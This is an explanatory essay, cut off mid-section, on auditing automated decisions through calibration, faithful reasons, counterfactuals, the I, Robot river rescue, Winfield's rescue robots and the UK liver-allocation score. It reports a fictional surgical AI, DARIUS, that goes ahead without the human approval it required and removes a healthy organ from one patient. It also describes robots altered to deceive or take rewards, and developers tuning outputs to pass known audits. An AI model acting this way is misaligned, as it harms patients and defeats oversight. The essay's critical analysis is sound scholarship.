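# Auditing an Algorithmic Decision: Predicted Probabilities, Stated Reasons and Their Limits

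## What an audit of one automated decision looks at

An algorithm audit systematically examines how a decision-making computer system was built and how it behaves, against criteria set in advance. Banks use such systems to screen loan applications, employers to sort job candidates, and prisons to estimate who will reoffend. The auditor may be an employee of the organisation that runs the system, a firm it hires, or an outsider such as a regulator or journalist. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares algorithm audits to car testing in the United States, where federal agencies check that vehicles meet safety rules and that manufacturers' fuel-economy figures are accurate.

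Most audits examine a system's behaviour over thousands of cases, but someone who has lost a job or a loan usually wants to know about their own. An auditor of a single case may have the numbers the system computed, the results of rerunning it on altered inputs, and the reasons the system or its owner gives. How much each of these proves depends on which part of the decision is in dispute.

### The parts of a decision

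A warehouse fire alarm, for example, has sensors that measure temperature, smoke density and how fast the temperature is rising. These readings are the *inputs*. A statistical model uses them to compute a *predicted probability*, a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that a fire has started. At 02:10 one night it computes 0.27. The builders wanted to limit the combined harm from missed fires and false alarms, which is the system's *objective*. They therefore chose a *decision rule* that sounds the siren whenever the predicted probability exceeds 0.20. So the siren sounds, which is the *action*. The device then stores a time-stamped *decision record* of the readings, the predicted probability, its internal state and the action.

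The 20% threshold reflects a judgement about harm. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed fire does *C* units. At predicted probability *p*, sounding the siren does 1 − *p* units of harm on average and staying silent does *p* × *C*, so sounding it does less harm whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *C*). A threshold of 20% fits only *C* = 4, meaning a missed fire is four times as bad as a needless evacuation. An owner who thinks it is 99 times as bad should sound the siren at 1%. Owners can disagree about *C*, and better predictions would not settle that disagreement.

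*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Its inputs are 43 facts about a prisoner: 20 that cannot change, such as age at the onset of criminal activity, and 23 that can, such as level of education. A simple weighted formula (logistic regression) turns them into a predicted risk that the person will be back in prison under a new sentence within five years of release. Thresholds then sort that risk into low, medium or high. Social workers, psychologists and lawyers on the prison staff use the level in their evaluations, which judges consider when a prisoner asks for parole. Because a judge makes the final decision, an auditor who finds a mistake in the score has not yet shown that it changed the outcome.

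### One decision and the average

Suppose there was no fire at 02:10, only dust burning on a heater. The 0.27 could still be a good prediction, since it implies a 73% chance of no fire. Only a run of similar cases can show whether the model is calibrated at that value, meaning that about 27% of the nights given a 27% chance of fire turn out to have one. An audit of the single night can check, for example, whether the readings were accurate, whether the intended version of the model was running, and whether the siren followed the rule.

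A system can pass an audit of its overall performance and fail an audit of one decision, or the reverse. A smoke alarm that works on 999 nights out of 1,000 has an excellent average, but a cobweb over the sensor may have kept it silent through a real fire on the remaining night. Singh and Castillo cite an external audit of RisCanvi which found that it misses many people who do reoffend, and that its false-positive rate differs markedly between nationals and foreigners. A particular prisoner's score may still rest on accurate inputs and turn out right. New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur use as their case study, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, based on figures such as the selection rate for each sex and ethnic group. Those rates could be equal across every group even if the tool rejected one candidate because it misread her résumé.

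Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, attribute the gap to developers training and evaluating models on average performance. They list four reasons a person may be an exception: the training data includes too few similar people, the model is too simple to capture the real pattern, the population differs from the one in the data, or the system never receives relevant facts. For instance, a computer science department that admits graduate students on major and grades alone will miss a strong applicant whose experience came from a job. They argue that when the possible harm is high, the decision-maker should presume the person is an exception until there is good evidence otherwise.

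Two alarm models might be equally accurate over a year yet compute 0.27 and 0.18 from the same readings at 02:10, a problem researchers call predictive multiplicity. Whether the siren sounds may then depend on which model the owner installed, and as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out, a decision that turns on such a choice is hard to justify on its merits. Singh and Castillo built many similarly accurate models from data on more than 17,500 prison releases and found that the models agreed about individuals far more than in the theoretical worst case. They propose resolving the remaining disagreements by giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns.

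### Explanations, justifications and stated reasons

An *explanation* is an account of what produced a decision, while a *justification* is an account of why the decision was right, or at least permissible. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what the social sciences know about explaining, makes the same distinction. Legal usage can differ. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as part of a justification, which suits judges, whose written grounds should both explain and justify their decisions. An automated decision can easily have one without the other.

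Suppose the warehouse burns and the siren stays silent. Engineers find that the model computed 0.45, and that the manager had raised the threshold to 0.60 after neighbours complained about the noise. This accurately explains the silence but does not justify it. Now suppose the siren sounds during a real kitchen fire, and the manager tells the insurer that kitchen smoke set it off. Smoke would be a good reason to sound the alarm, but the decision record shows that it was not the cause, because the kitchen sensor had not worked for a week and exhaust from a forklift in the loading bay had pushed the number past 0.20.

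What the manager told the insurer is an example of *stated reasons*, the account of a decision given by the system itself or by those who run it. Stated reasons, like any explanation, are *faithful* if they report what produced the decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that people refused credit need a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, because they can't learn much from formulas and weights about whether the refusal was lawful. The kitchen fire shows why the technical explanation is still needed, because anyone who asked only for a justification would have accepted the manager's story.

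*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) considers purpose as well as cause and justification. It recounts a case near Los Angeles in which a bystander at a fight pressed the buttons on a patrol robot to reach the police. The robot placed no call and continued on its route, advising people not to litter. The tasks its designers gave it would explain that behaviour. Someone who objects that a machine with buttons on a public boardwalk should have had other tasks too is criticising its objective.

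Faithfulness is hard to establish from the wording of an account. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge who mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a recidivism score for the model's reasoning. They argue that people's ratings of explanations can't establish faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that showing users perform better with explanations can't establish it. For example, a system could highlight random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached them.

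No agreed formal definition has emerged since. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing tests of verbal explanations only compare a model's outputs with one another, so they measure consistency and don't examine the inner process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes every test as a proxy. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a workable one, which is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The manager's story fails that test, because an observer who believed it would expect kitchen smoke to set off the siren the following night, and with a dead sensor it would not. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

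### Two kinds of "what if"

A *counterfactual about the model* is a claim about what the system would have decided if its inputs had been different. An auditor with a working copy can test one by changing the inputs. If the auditor enters the readings from 02:10 with the temperature ten degrees lower, the model computes 0.14 and the siren does not sound. Such trials can supply a counterfactual explanation, which names a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision, or a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output.

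A *counterfactual about the world* concerns what would have happened to people if the action had been different, such as whether the night watchman would have died if the siren had stayed silent at 02:10. Rerunning the model can't answer this, because the model doesn't represent the watchman. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) makes a related distinction between changing a prediction and changing the state of affairs it predicts. For example, putting a wet cloth over the temperature sensor lowers the predicted probability but doesn't put out the fire. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), explanation tools by default describe the model, not the world, although vendors commonly market them for high-stakes real-world decisions.

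To reach the watchman an auditor needs a second model, one of how fires and people behave. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) sets out the standard procedure in three steps. Infer the hidden circumstances of that night from what actually happened (where the watchman was, how dry the pallets were). Change the one action, from siren to silence. Then work out the consequences with those circumstances held fixed. Skipping the first step gives the answer to a different question, as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) shows with a pair of formulas for driving. For the alarm they become:

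$$\Pr(\text{harm if silent} \mid B) = \sum_{c} \Pr(\text{harm if silent} \mid c)\,\Pr(c \mid B)$$

$$\Pr(\text{harm if silent} \mid B, A) = \sum_{c} \Pr(\text{harm if silent} \mid c)\,\Pr(c \mid B, A)$$

Here *B* is everything observed before the decision, *A* is what followed, and *c* ranges over the possible circumstances of the night, including hidden ones. The upper formula averages over all nights that could have begun with those readings. The lower formula averages only over those that also fit what happened afterwards, and is the one relevant to the watchman.

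Even perfect statistics may not be enough to fill in the lower formula. Imagine a long series of fires in which chance alone determined whether the siren worked, and someone was hurt in half the fires with the siren and half the fires without it. Perhaps the siren makes no difference to anyone. Or perhaps on half the nights it wakes a person who would otherwise have been hurt, and on the other half it sends a person who would have been safe into a smoke-filled stairwell. Both explanations fit the same figures, but for a night when the siren sounded and nobody was hurt, the first implies that silence would have been harmless and the second implies that it would have hurt someone. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, using the example of a boat that might have taken another heading in the same unseen current.

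An added assumption can settle which explanation is right. If the siren never harms anyone who would have been safe without it, the stairwell story is ruled out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) mentions this kind of assumption, called monotonicity, in discussing bail. A defendant in pretrial detention cannot fail to appear for trial, so the decision to detain hides whether that person would have appeared if released. An auditor who reports what would have happened to someone should therefore report the assumption too, since the records alone may be compatible with the opposite answer.

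### What an auditor can see

How far any of these inquiries gets depends on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and add "outside-the-box" for information about how developers built and deployed a system. Applied to the alarm, with the records of individual decisions as a separate item, the levels look like this:

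| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Enter chosen readings and see whether the siren sounds | How far each case lay from the threshold |
| Probabilities (a form of grey-box) | Read the 0.27 and separate the prediction from the rule; with a list of real fires, test calibration | How the model arrived at the number |
| Code and weights (white-box) | Trace the computation and look for faults that no test input has triggered | Why the builders chose this model and this objective |
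| Training data and documents (outside-the-box) | Look for missing or mislabelled fires; read what the builders aimed at | How the finished model behaves, since the same data can yield many models |
| Decision records | Establish the readings, the number and the action at 02:10 | What silence would have led to |

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. It tests the model in use, does not expose trade secrets, and works the same way when the developer changes the design. They also hold that its results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues trust it less because a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. They add that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. To audit a single past decision, the auditor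 must also know that the model answering queries today is the one that made that decision.

Documents can reveal a poor objective that tests might take years to detect. Cen and Alur cite Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the problem went undetected until 2019 and became public only in 2021, through a whistleblower.

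How useful records are depends on the form in which the auditor receives them. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting recidivism and one predicting healthcare coverage, in which the auditor had the simple task of comparing results between groups. The auditor's error could rise sharply when the organisation had trimmed or anonymised the individual records. Aggregate statistics with a little random noise protect privacy and can work well for such group comparisons, but they are useless to the watchman because the noise is meant to hide any one person's record.

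An auditor can put four questions to any automated decision.

1. **Were the predictions right?** This takes outcomes from many similar cases, plus a check on the inputs in this one.
2. **Did they produce the decision?** The decision record and reruns of the model bear on this. Stated reasons count only as far as they are faithful.
3. **Was the objective acceptable?** Someone decided that a missed fire was four times as bad as a false alarm, and that choice needs a justification.
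4. **Who answers for it?** The candidates for the alarm include its maker, the manager who moved the threshold and whoever left a dead sensor in the kitchen. Much of US law considers intent, as Cen and Alur note, and a trained model contains no evidence of what its developers were thinking. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty to explain certain high-risk decisions on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which need not be the company that built it.

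## The rescue robot that chose the person with the better odds

In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, a crash throws two cars into a river. Del Spooner, a police detective, is in one, and a girl named Sarah is in the other. A robot saves Spooner, and Sarah drowns. Spooner later tells this story to Susan Calvin, a scientist who works on giving robots human-like behaviour, to explain why he hates them. The essay *Asimov’s 4th Law of Robotics*, on the data-science website KDnuggets, reproduces their exchange. Calvin supposes that the robot read both victims' vital signs and calculated from them. Spooner agrees, and says he was "the logical choice to save" because he had a 45% chance of survival and Sarah had 11%. But he says that Sarah was somebody's baby, and that a human being would have known 11% was more than enough.

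Neither Spooner nor Calvin doubts the two numbers or suggests that the robot malfunctioned, but Spooner still thinks the decision was wrong. Calvin is guessing at what the robot must have calculated, and the figures come from Spooner, so the audience learns the robot's reasons second-hand. An auditor would want a decision record to check them against, and the conversation doesn't provide one.

### From the river to the road

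The film takes its title and its robots' rules from Isaac Asimov, whose First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The law does not settle whom to save from the river, because the robot will fail one of two people whatever it does. The essay on KDnuggets argues that Asimov did not foresee the need for a law about choosing between human lives, and then discusses self-driving cars. Fabio Ciucci, the founder of an Italian company, had given its author a case in which two children run in front of an autonomous car with one passenger, and the car can spare either the children or the passenger. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) begins with a similar example, in which a car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother.

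In one survey that KDnuggets cites, 76% of people agreed that a driverless car should sacrifice its passenger rather than kill ten pedestrians, and they still agreed when they imagined themselves or a relative in the car. But when asked which car they would buy, they much preferred one that protected them. A study in *Science* that polled about 2,000 people found a similar split. In KDnuggets' own poll, however, respondents were much more willing to ride in a car that might kill them to save several pedestrians than in one that would do the opposite. All these answers were hypothetical, including those about which car to buy.

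These surveys leave out the prediction involved in the film's rescue. They specify who will die under each option, so respondents can disagree only about the objective. Spooner's robot had to estimate the outcomes first, as a real car would. The car would also be steering into someone rather than failing to reach them, and one of the people at risk may have bought the car. A majority view about cars is therefore weak evidence about what the robot should have done in the river.

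### What "45%" means for one man

Spooner will either live or die, so the 45% can't describe his own outcome in the way that his weight describes his body. Like the fire alarm's 27%, it is a claim about everyone who gets the same number. Writing $\hat{p}$ for the predicted probability, calibration requires

$$\Pr(\text{survives} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

for every value of *p* that the model produces, including 0.45 and 0.11.

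To check this, an auditor collects many past rescues, along with the predictions the model made at the time. The auditor groups people with similar predictions, such as everyone between 40% and 50%, and compares each group's average prediction with the share who survived. The groups need to be large because luck can skew the results of small ones. If 100 people each have a 45% chance of surviving, anything from 35 to 55 survivors is unsurprising. With 10,000 people, that margin shrinks from ten percentage points either side to about one. Spooner's survival is consistent with a prediction of 45%, but also with 11% or 90%.

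A model can pass this test and still be useless for the choice in the river. Suppose half of the people who need rescuing are like Spooner and half are like Sarah, with true survival rates of 45% and 11%. A cruder model that gives everyone a 28% chance is perfectly calibrated, because 28% of the whole group survives. But it would give the robot no reason to go to one rather than the other.

A probability is calculated from how often something happens in a group, called the *reference class*, and everyone belongs to many such groups. Suppose there are records of 1,000 children whom robots pulled from sunken cars, and 110 survived, which gives Sarah her 11%. Suppose also that 100 of those children had been in near-freezing water and 50 of them survived, compared with 60 of the other 900. The survival rate is then 11% for all the children, 50% for those in near-freezing water and about 7% for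 the rest. If the river was near freezing and the model had no input for water temperature, it would still give Sarah 11%. The model could pass a calibration test on all 1,000 children and still send the robot away from the person with the better odds, assuming the cold did not improve Spooner's chances.

The model can't always use the narrowest class available, because each added detail leaves fewer cases. Children in near-freezing water might number 100, those of Sarah's age perhaps ten, and those of her age who were also trapped by a seat belt perhaps one or none, which is too few to calculate a frequency. Whoever builds the model has to decide when to stop adding details, and two competent builders may stop at different points and assign Sarah different probabilities.

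Calibration can also fail to carry over to new conditions. A model that is accurate for people whom lifeguards pull out of swimming pools may be far off for people in a river in winter, and an auditor couldn't tell this from the 45% figure alone. The robot's decision rule makes the problem worse. If it always goes to the person with the higher number, it will rarely rescue someone with an 11% chance when somebody else is in the water. The records will then contain few outcomes for low predictions in the situations where the predictions determine who is rescued. An auditor could use people with low odds who were alone in the water, but they may differ from Sarah in ways that matter, such as how quickly the robot could reach them.

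How accurate the predicted probabilities need to be depends on how the robot uses them. If it rescues the person with the higher probability, errors matter only when they reverse the order. If Spooner's true chance had been 30% and Sarah's 25%, the predictions would have been badly wrong, but the robot would still have picked the right person by its own standard. If the robot instead counted a child's life as four times an adult's, it would be comparing 0.45 with 0.44, and an error of two percentage points in either predicted probability could change whom it tries to rescue.

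### The same odds under different objectives

The film's robot apparently followed the rule of rescuing whoever had the highest chance of survival. If neither victim can survive without help, this rule also maximises the expected number of survivors, which is 0.45 if the robot goes to Spooner and 0.11 if it goes to Sarah.

Suppose a child's life should count for more, by some factor *w*. The robot should then go to Sarah only if 0.11 × *w* is greater than 0.45, so *w* must be greater than about 4.1. Even if a child's life counts double or triple, the robot should still go to Spooner. Suppose instead that the robot should maximise the expected years of life saved. If Spooner has 40 years ahead of him and Sarah has 70, the expected years saved are 18 for him and 7.7 for her. This objective would favour her only if he had fewer than about 17 years left.

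The robot could also hold a lottery, on the view that anyone with some chance of living has some claim to be rescued. If the odds in the draw match the chances of survival, Sarah wins with probability

$$\frac{0.11}{0.45 + 0.11} \approx 0.20.$$

Over 100 such accidents, always rescuing the person with the better odds would save 45 people on average. The weighted lottery would save about 38, or about seven fewer, and a coin toss would save 28. The lottery gives Sarah only about a 2% chance of surviving, because she has a 20% chance of being the one rescued and then an 11% chance of surviving. It lowers Spooner's chance from 45% to 36%. Whether that trade is fair depends on how much it matters to have a chance at all, and defenders of lotteries think it matters a good deal.

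All of these calculations assume that 45% and 11% are the chances of surviving *if rescued*. Spooner only says "chance of survival", and the phrase is ambiguous. If 45% had been his chance of getting out by himself, it would have been a reason to leave him and help Sarah. What the robot needs is the difference that a rescue makes:

$$\text{benefit} = \Pr(\text{survives if rescued}) - \Pr(\text{survives if left})$$

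Suppose Spooner had a 40% chance of escaping unaided and Sarah had none. Trying to rescue him would raise his chance to 45%, and trying to rescue her would raise hers to 11%. The expected number of survivors is 0.45 if the robot goes to him and 0.40 + 0.11 = 0.51 if it goes to her. The robot should therefore try to save Sarah, even if it gives no extra weight to children. She would benefit more than Spooner whenever his unaided chance exceeds 34%.

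KDnuggets describes the crash as certain death for everyone in the cars. On that assumption, neither person would survive without help, so rescue raises their chances by 45 and 11 points, and the robot made the choice that saves more people on average. But its rule would pick the wrong person in any accident where the stronger victim could probably swim to the bank. An auditor who sees only the 45% and the 11% can't tell these situations apart. The difference also matters outside fiction, since Britain's scheme for allocating donor livers estimates how patients would fare with and without a transplant.

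Benefit is harder to verify than survival after rescue because it depends on whether a person would survive with rescue and without it, and only one of those outcomes can be observed. Comparing people who were rescued with people who were not doesn't solve this by itself, because rescuers don't choose at random. If they tend to leave people who can already swim, those left behind will do well, and rescue will look less useful than it is.

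### Spooner's complaint, premise by premise

Spooner's few sentences to Calvin contain an argument, which can be written out as follows.

1. The robot gave Spooner a 45% chance and Sarah an 11% chance.
2. It saved him because his chance was higher.
3. Sarah was a child, and a child has a stronger claim to rescue than an adult.
4. An 11% chance is enough for that claim to prevail.
5. A human rescuer would have known this.
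6. Therefore the robot should have saved Sarah.

A decision record would settle the first premise, and outcomes from many other rescues would help show whether the two numbers were accurate. The second premise is a claim about the model, so an auditor could test it by swapping the numbers and running the decision again. If the robot still went to Spooner when his chance was 11%, perhaps because his car was closer, the odds did not explain its choice.

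People can agree about every survival probability in the river and still disagree about the third premise, so no survival figures are evidence for or against it.

The fourth premise is partly about numbers. Spooner seems to have a threshold in mind, above which a child comes first and the adult's odds no longer matter. This rule is more demanding than giving a child's life extra weight, because it sends the robot to Sarah even if Spooner's chance is 99%. Extra weight would give the same result only if a child's life counted at least nine times as much as an adult's. The probabilities can't show that 11% is enough, but they do show that in 100 accidents like this one, always choosing the child would save about 11 people instead of 45. Spooner might well accept those additional deaths, since he would have been the one not rescued.

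The fifth premise is a claim about people that psychologists could investigate by studying what rescuers do. The obvious reply is that human rescuers judge odds too. A lifeguard considers which of two swimmers in trouble she can reach in time, and ambulance crews at a major accident may pass over someone who is very unlikely to live. If Spooner objects to weighing the odds at all, his objection applies to these rescuers as much as to the robot.

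But he may mean something narrower. A lifeguard can consider the odds and still give a child more than four times the weight of an adult, and ordinary rescue practice doesn't show that she would be wrong. She would also lack exact figures, so on seeing two sinking cars she might swim to the child without knowing that the man was four times as likely to live. She might choose differently if she knew that his chance was 45% and the child's was 11%, so premise five may be appealing partly because human rescuers don't know the odds.

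The essay on KDnuggets partly sides with Spooner, saying that such choices need human empathy, which recognises that every situation is different. That is a weak standard for an audit, because empathy for Sarah and empathy for Spooner favour opposite choices, and the essay offers no way to decide between them.

### A surgical system and a missing number

A short story on the online forum LessWrong sets the same problem in a hospital. It is an open letter in which Dr Schnauss, who has lost his post as head of a surgical robotics department, defends an autonomous surgical system named DARIUS. Patient A, aged 49, has diabetes and is waiting for a pancreas. Patient B, aged 38, has liver cancer that has spread to the pancreas.

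At 02:38 DARIUS begins transplanting a dead motorcyclist's pancreas into A, to whom it had given a 61.5% chance of surviving the next month. A has a seizure during the operation, and at 02:52 DARIUS lowers the figure to 31%. B has a 53% chance without new organs and 74% with them. DARIUS must get human approval before it changes course, so it sends two requests to the monitoring room, but the doctor on duty is ill and in the bathroom. At 02:57, with no reply, it goes ahead. It takes the donor pancreas out of A, removes half of A's healthy liver, and transplants both into B. B wakes at 03:20. DARIUS pronounces A dead at 03:29.

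Schnauss insists that DARIUS did not malfunction and that its logs set out its reasoning in a form people can read. He accuses the hospital of hiding the crucial figures when it published a timeline that mentioned only an updated risk-benefit analysis, and he supplies B's two percentages himself. With those, a reader can nearly complete the calculation. If the objective is the expected number of survivors after a month, then

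$$\text{continue with A: } 0.31 + 0.53 = 0.84$$

$$\text{switch to B: } 0.74 + a$$

where *a* is A's chance of surviving the month without the donor pancreas and with half a liver. Switching is better only if *a* is greater than 0.10. Schnauss never gives this number, and neither does the timeline. If it was 0.15, the switch would save one extra person in every 20 such cases. If it was 0.05, DARIUS reduced the expected number of survivors and killed a patient in the process. A log can be perfectly readable and still leave its reader unable to tell which of these happened.

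The omission is easy to miss because 74% looks much better than 31%. Schnauss encourages the comparison by asking whether a gambler would rather play a game with an 80% chance of winning or one with a 20% chance. But the gambler is choosing one game for himself, while DARIUS had two patients whose chances both depended on where the organs went. The benefit formula correctly compares how much the organs changed each patient's chance. Receiving them raised B's chance by 21 percentage points, from 53% to 74%, and losing them lowered A's from 31% to whatever chance he had left.

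Schnauss also relies on a test in which DARIUS's survival estimates for 10,000 new patients were accurate to within 0.12%. He doesn't explain what that figure measures. If it means that the overall survival rate came within 0.12 percentage points of the prediction, it is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that gives everyone the average could do as well. Such a close match would also depend partly on luck. If every patient had a 60% chance of survival, the overall rate would typically vary by about half a percentage point between groups of 10,000, however good the model was. The test gives the least support to the missing number, because probably few of the test patients had a transplant reversed halfway through and then lost half their liver.

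The doctor gets back at 03:03 and tries to cancel. DARIUS pauses, lists the risks and asks for confirmation, and the doctor telephones Schnauss, who decides at 03:07 to let it continue. By then the pancreas is on ice and A's liver is partly cut away, so Schnauss faces a different choice from the one at 02:57. If putting the pancreas back would now give A less than a 21% chance of surviving, going back would yield fewer than 0.21 + 0.53 = 0.74 expected survivors, and continuing would be better whatever the value of *a*. Schnauss could therefore have been right at 03:07 even if DARIUS was wrong ten minutes earlier. An auditor would need to examine the two decisions separately, using the numbers that applied at each time, because otherwise the damage DARIUS did in the first few minutes would count as a reason for letting it finish.

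Even a high value of *a* would leave a serious objection. The robot in the river failed to help Sarah, but DARIUS cut a healthy organ out of A to improve someone else's odds. Many people who would accept the robot's choice on the basis of expected survivors would reject what DARIUS did. Schnauss replies that both patients signed the standard waiver, and that the best course of action is a fact and not a decision. But it becomes a fact only after someone has chosen the objective. Survival estimates cannot show whether signing a long hospital form amounts to consent to losing half a liver, or whether the hospital should have let DARIUS proceed after five minutes of silence.

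### Real robots with two people to save

Engineers have built a small version of the river dilemma. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used small wheeled robots in a 220 by 180 centimetre arena, where a 60-centimetre square counted as a hole. One robot, called A after Asimov, had to reach a goal on the far side without falling in. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. It could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, and the researchers sent it straight towards the hole.

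Robot A uses a program called the consequence engine, which takes the current positions of both robots every half second and simulates the next ten seconds for each action A could take. Each action is a drive to one point on a grid around the hole and the goal. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it can simulate 300 seconds, or about 30 actions. The robot is too small to run the simulation itself, so a laptop runs it while a camera system tracks the positions.

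The program then scores the danger in each simulated outcome. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler example that has four actions and a scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and the robot could block the person's way by moving ahead and to the right.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
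| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Low-speed collision |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

The robot's rule is to take the action that is least dangerous for the human. If every action is equally safe for the human, the robot takes one that is safe for itself. Here the lowest score in the human column is 4, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and accepts a collision. The 4 and the 10 are the engineers' ratings of how bad an outcome would be, not predicted probabilities, so they can't be checked against frequencies as Spooner's 45% could be. An auditor could check whether the simulator predicts the robots' movements correctly, but would have to ask separately whether a low-speed collision should be rated 4.

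Winfield based his robots' ethics on consequences partly because a machine can estimate them. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* he says it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows an ethics of duty or virtue. He is modest about the result, telling Elektor, an electronics magazine, that his robots cannot choose whether to behave ethically because their behaviour is hard-wired.

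When one H-robot was in danger, A saved it every time. A left its route, moved into H's path so that H's obstacle avoidance turned H away from the hole, and then continued to the goal. The researchers next added a second stand-in for a human, H2, at the same distance from the hole, and gave A no rule for choosing between them. Winfield (2014) explains in a blog post that he thought ethicists rather than engineers should decide on such a rule, and that the team also wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma.

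In 33 runs, A saved one robot 16 times, both robots 3 times and neither robot 14 times. In the runs where it saved neither, it had had time to save one. The videos showed that A started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, turned towards that one and was too late to save either. Winfield calls this dithering. He first wrote that the robot "changes its mind", but after a reader objected he conceded that it had no mind to change, although it does change its decision.

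The successes were largely due to chance. Winfield and colleagues attributed them to noise, since the robots never started at exactly the same place or moment. In some runs the consequence engine happened to detect danger to one H-robot slightly before the other, and A reached that robot before the second warning could divert it. A log of such a run would show that a small difference in timing explains why A saved H and not H2, but that difference does not justify letting H2 fall in.

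The 14 failures are harder to audit. Every half second the robot simulated its options and headed for a robot in danger, as the engineers intended. An auditor who examined any one of those decisions might find nothing wrong with it. The fault only shows up over several seconds, because A's controller kept no memory of its earlier decisions and nothing in it favored finishing a rescue already started. A useful record would therefore have to cover the whole episode, which is one argument for the "ethical black box" that Winfield later proposed for robots.

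Almost any rule for breaking ties would have helped if the robot had stuck to the result. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot facing two equally bad options picks one at random and doesn't waver. In the 33 runs, A saved 22 of the 66 robots in danger. Saving one in each of the 14 failed runs would have brought the total to 36. A lottery would therefore have saved more robots here, although it would save fewer people on average in the film's dilemma, where the odds are unequal.

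Better predictions and firmer choices do not ensure that a robot has a good objective. Vanderelst and Winfield tested this with two humanoid robots playing a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot stood in for a human player. The other had the right answer and could predict where the player was heading and what would happen if it intervened. It originally pointed out the right answer whenever the player was about to get it wrong. The researchers then made a trivial change to the code that rates how desirable each outcome is, and the robot took the reward for itself. Another similar change made it steer the player towards the wrong answer.

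All three versions made predictions the same way, so an auditor who tested only the predictions could not have told the helpful robot from the harmful one. They differed in how the program valued the outcomes, which an auditor could find by reading the code or by watching what the robot did when the player was about to win. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone can't prevent this kind of misuse and that regulation and legislation will be needed. They regard robots as tools and hold that people are always responsible for how robots behave.

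## The UK algorithm that ranks patients for a liver

The UK's system for offering donated livers estimates how long each patient would live with a transplant and without one. This is meant to avoid choosing the patient with the best odds after a transplant when someone else would gain more from it. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the system in March 2018. When a suitable liver becomes available, a program gives each eligible patient on the national waiting list a Transplant Benefit Score, and staff offer the liver to the patient with the highest score. If that patient's surgeon declines it, they offer it to the patient with the next-highest score.

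Under the previous system, transplant centres received livers by region and gave priority to patients with the most severe disease. A working group set up in 2013 looked for a replacement that would result in the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. In 2014 the group recommended ranking patients by benefit.

### Two predictions and a subtraction

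The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 22 inputs. Sixteen describe the patient, including age, type of liver disease, blood test results, whether the patient is in hospital and, for people with liver cancer, the number and size of the tumours. The other six concern the donor and the match, such as the donor's age, cause of death and blood group compatibility.

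One statistical model uses these inputs to predict the patient's survival with the liver on offer, and another predicts survival on the waiting list without a transplant. Both look only five years ahead. If $S(t)$ is the predicted probability that the patient is still alive after *t* years, the score is

$$\text{score} = \int_0^5 S_{\text{with}}(t)\,dt \;-\; \int_0^5 S_{\text{without}}(t)\,dt$$

Each integral is the average time that patients with these inputs would be alive over the next five years. The score is therefore the benefit formula from the river example, with time alive in place of the chance of survival. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe the models as predicting the chance of surviving five years. But they also put expected survival after a transplant at about 4.5 years, which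 makes sense only as time alive within the five-year window.

Many livers never go through this calculation. Patients who will die very soon without a transplant come first, in order of waiting time. When a donor's heart has stopped before donation, the liver goes to a transplant centre, which chooses the patient itself. For each remaining liver, the program makes a random draw, with a 90% chance of using the scores and a 10% chance of offering the liver to people with certain unusual complications, again in order of waiting time. A patient with the highest score in the country can therefore miss a liver because of the draw, and an auditor would need a record of the draw to know that this had happened.

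### What the five-year limit does

Suppose that doctors somehow knew exactly how long two patients would live.

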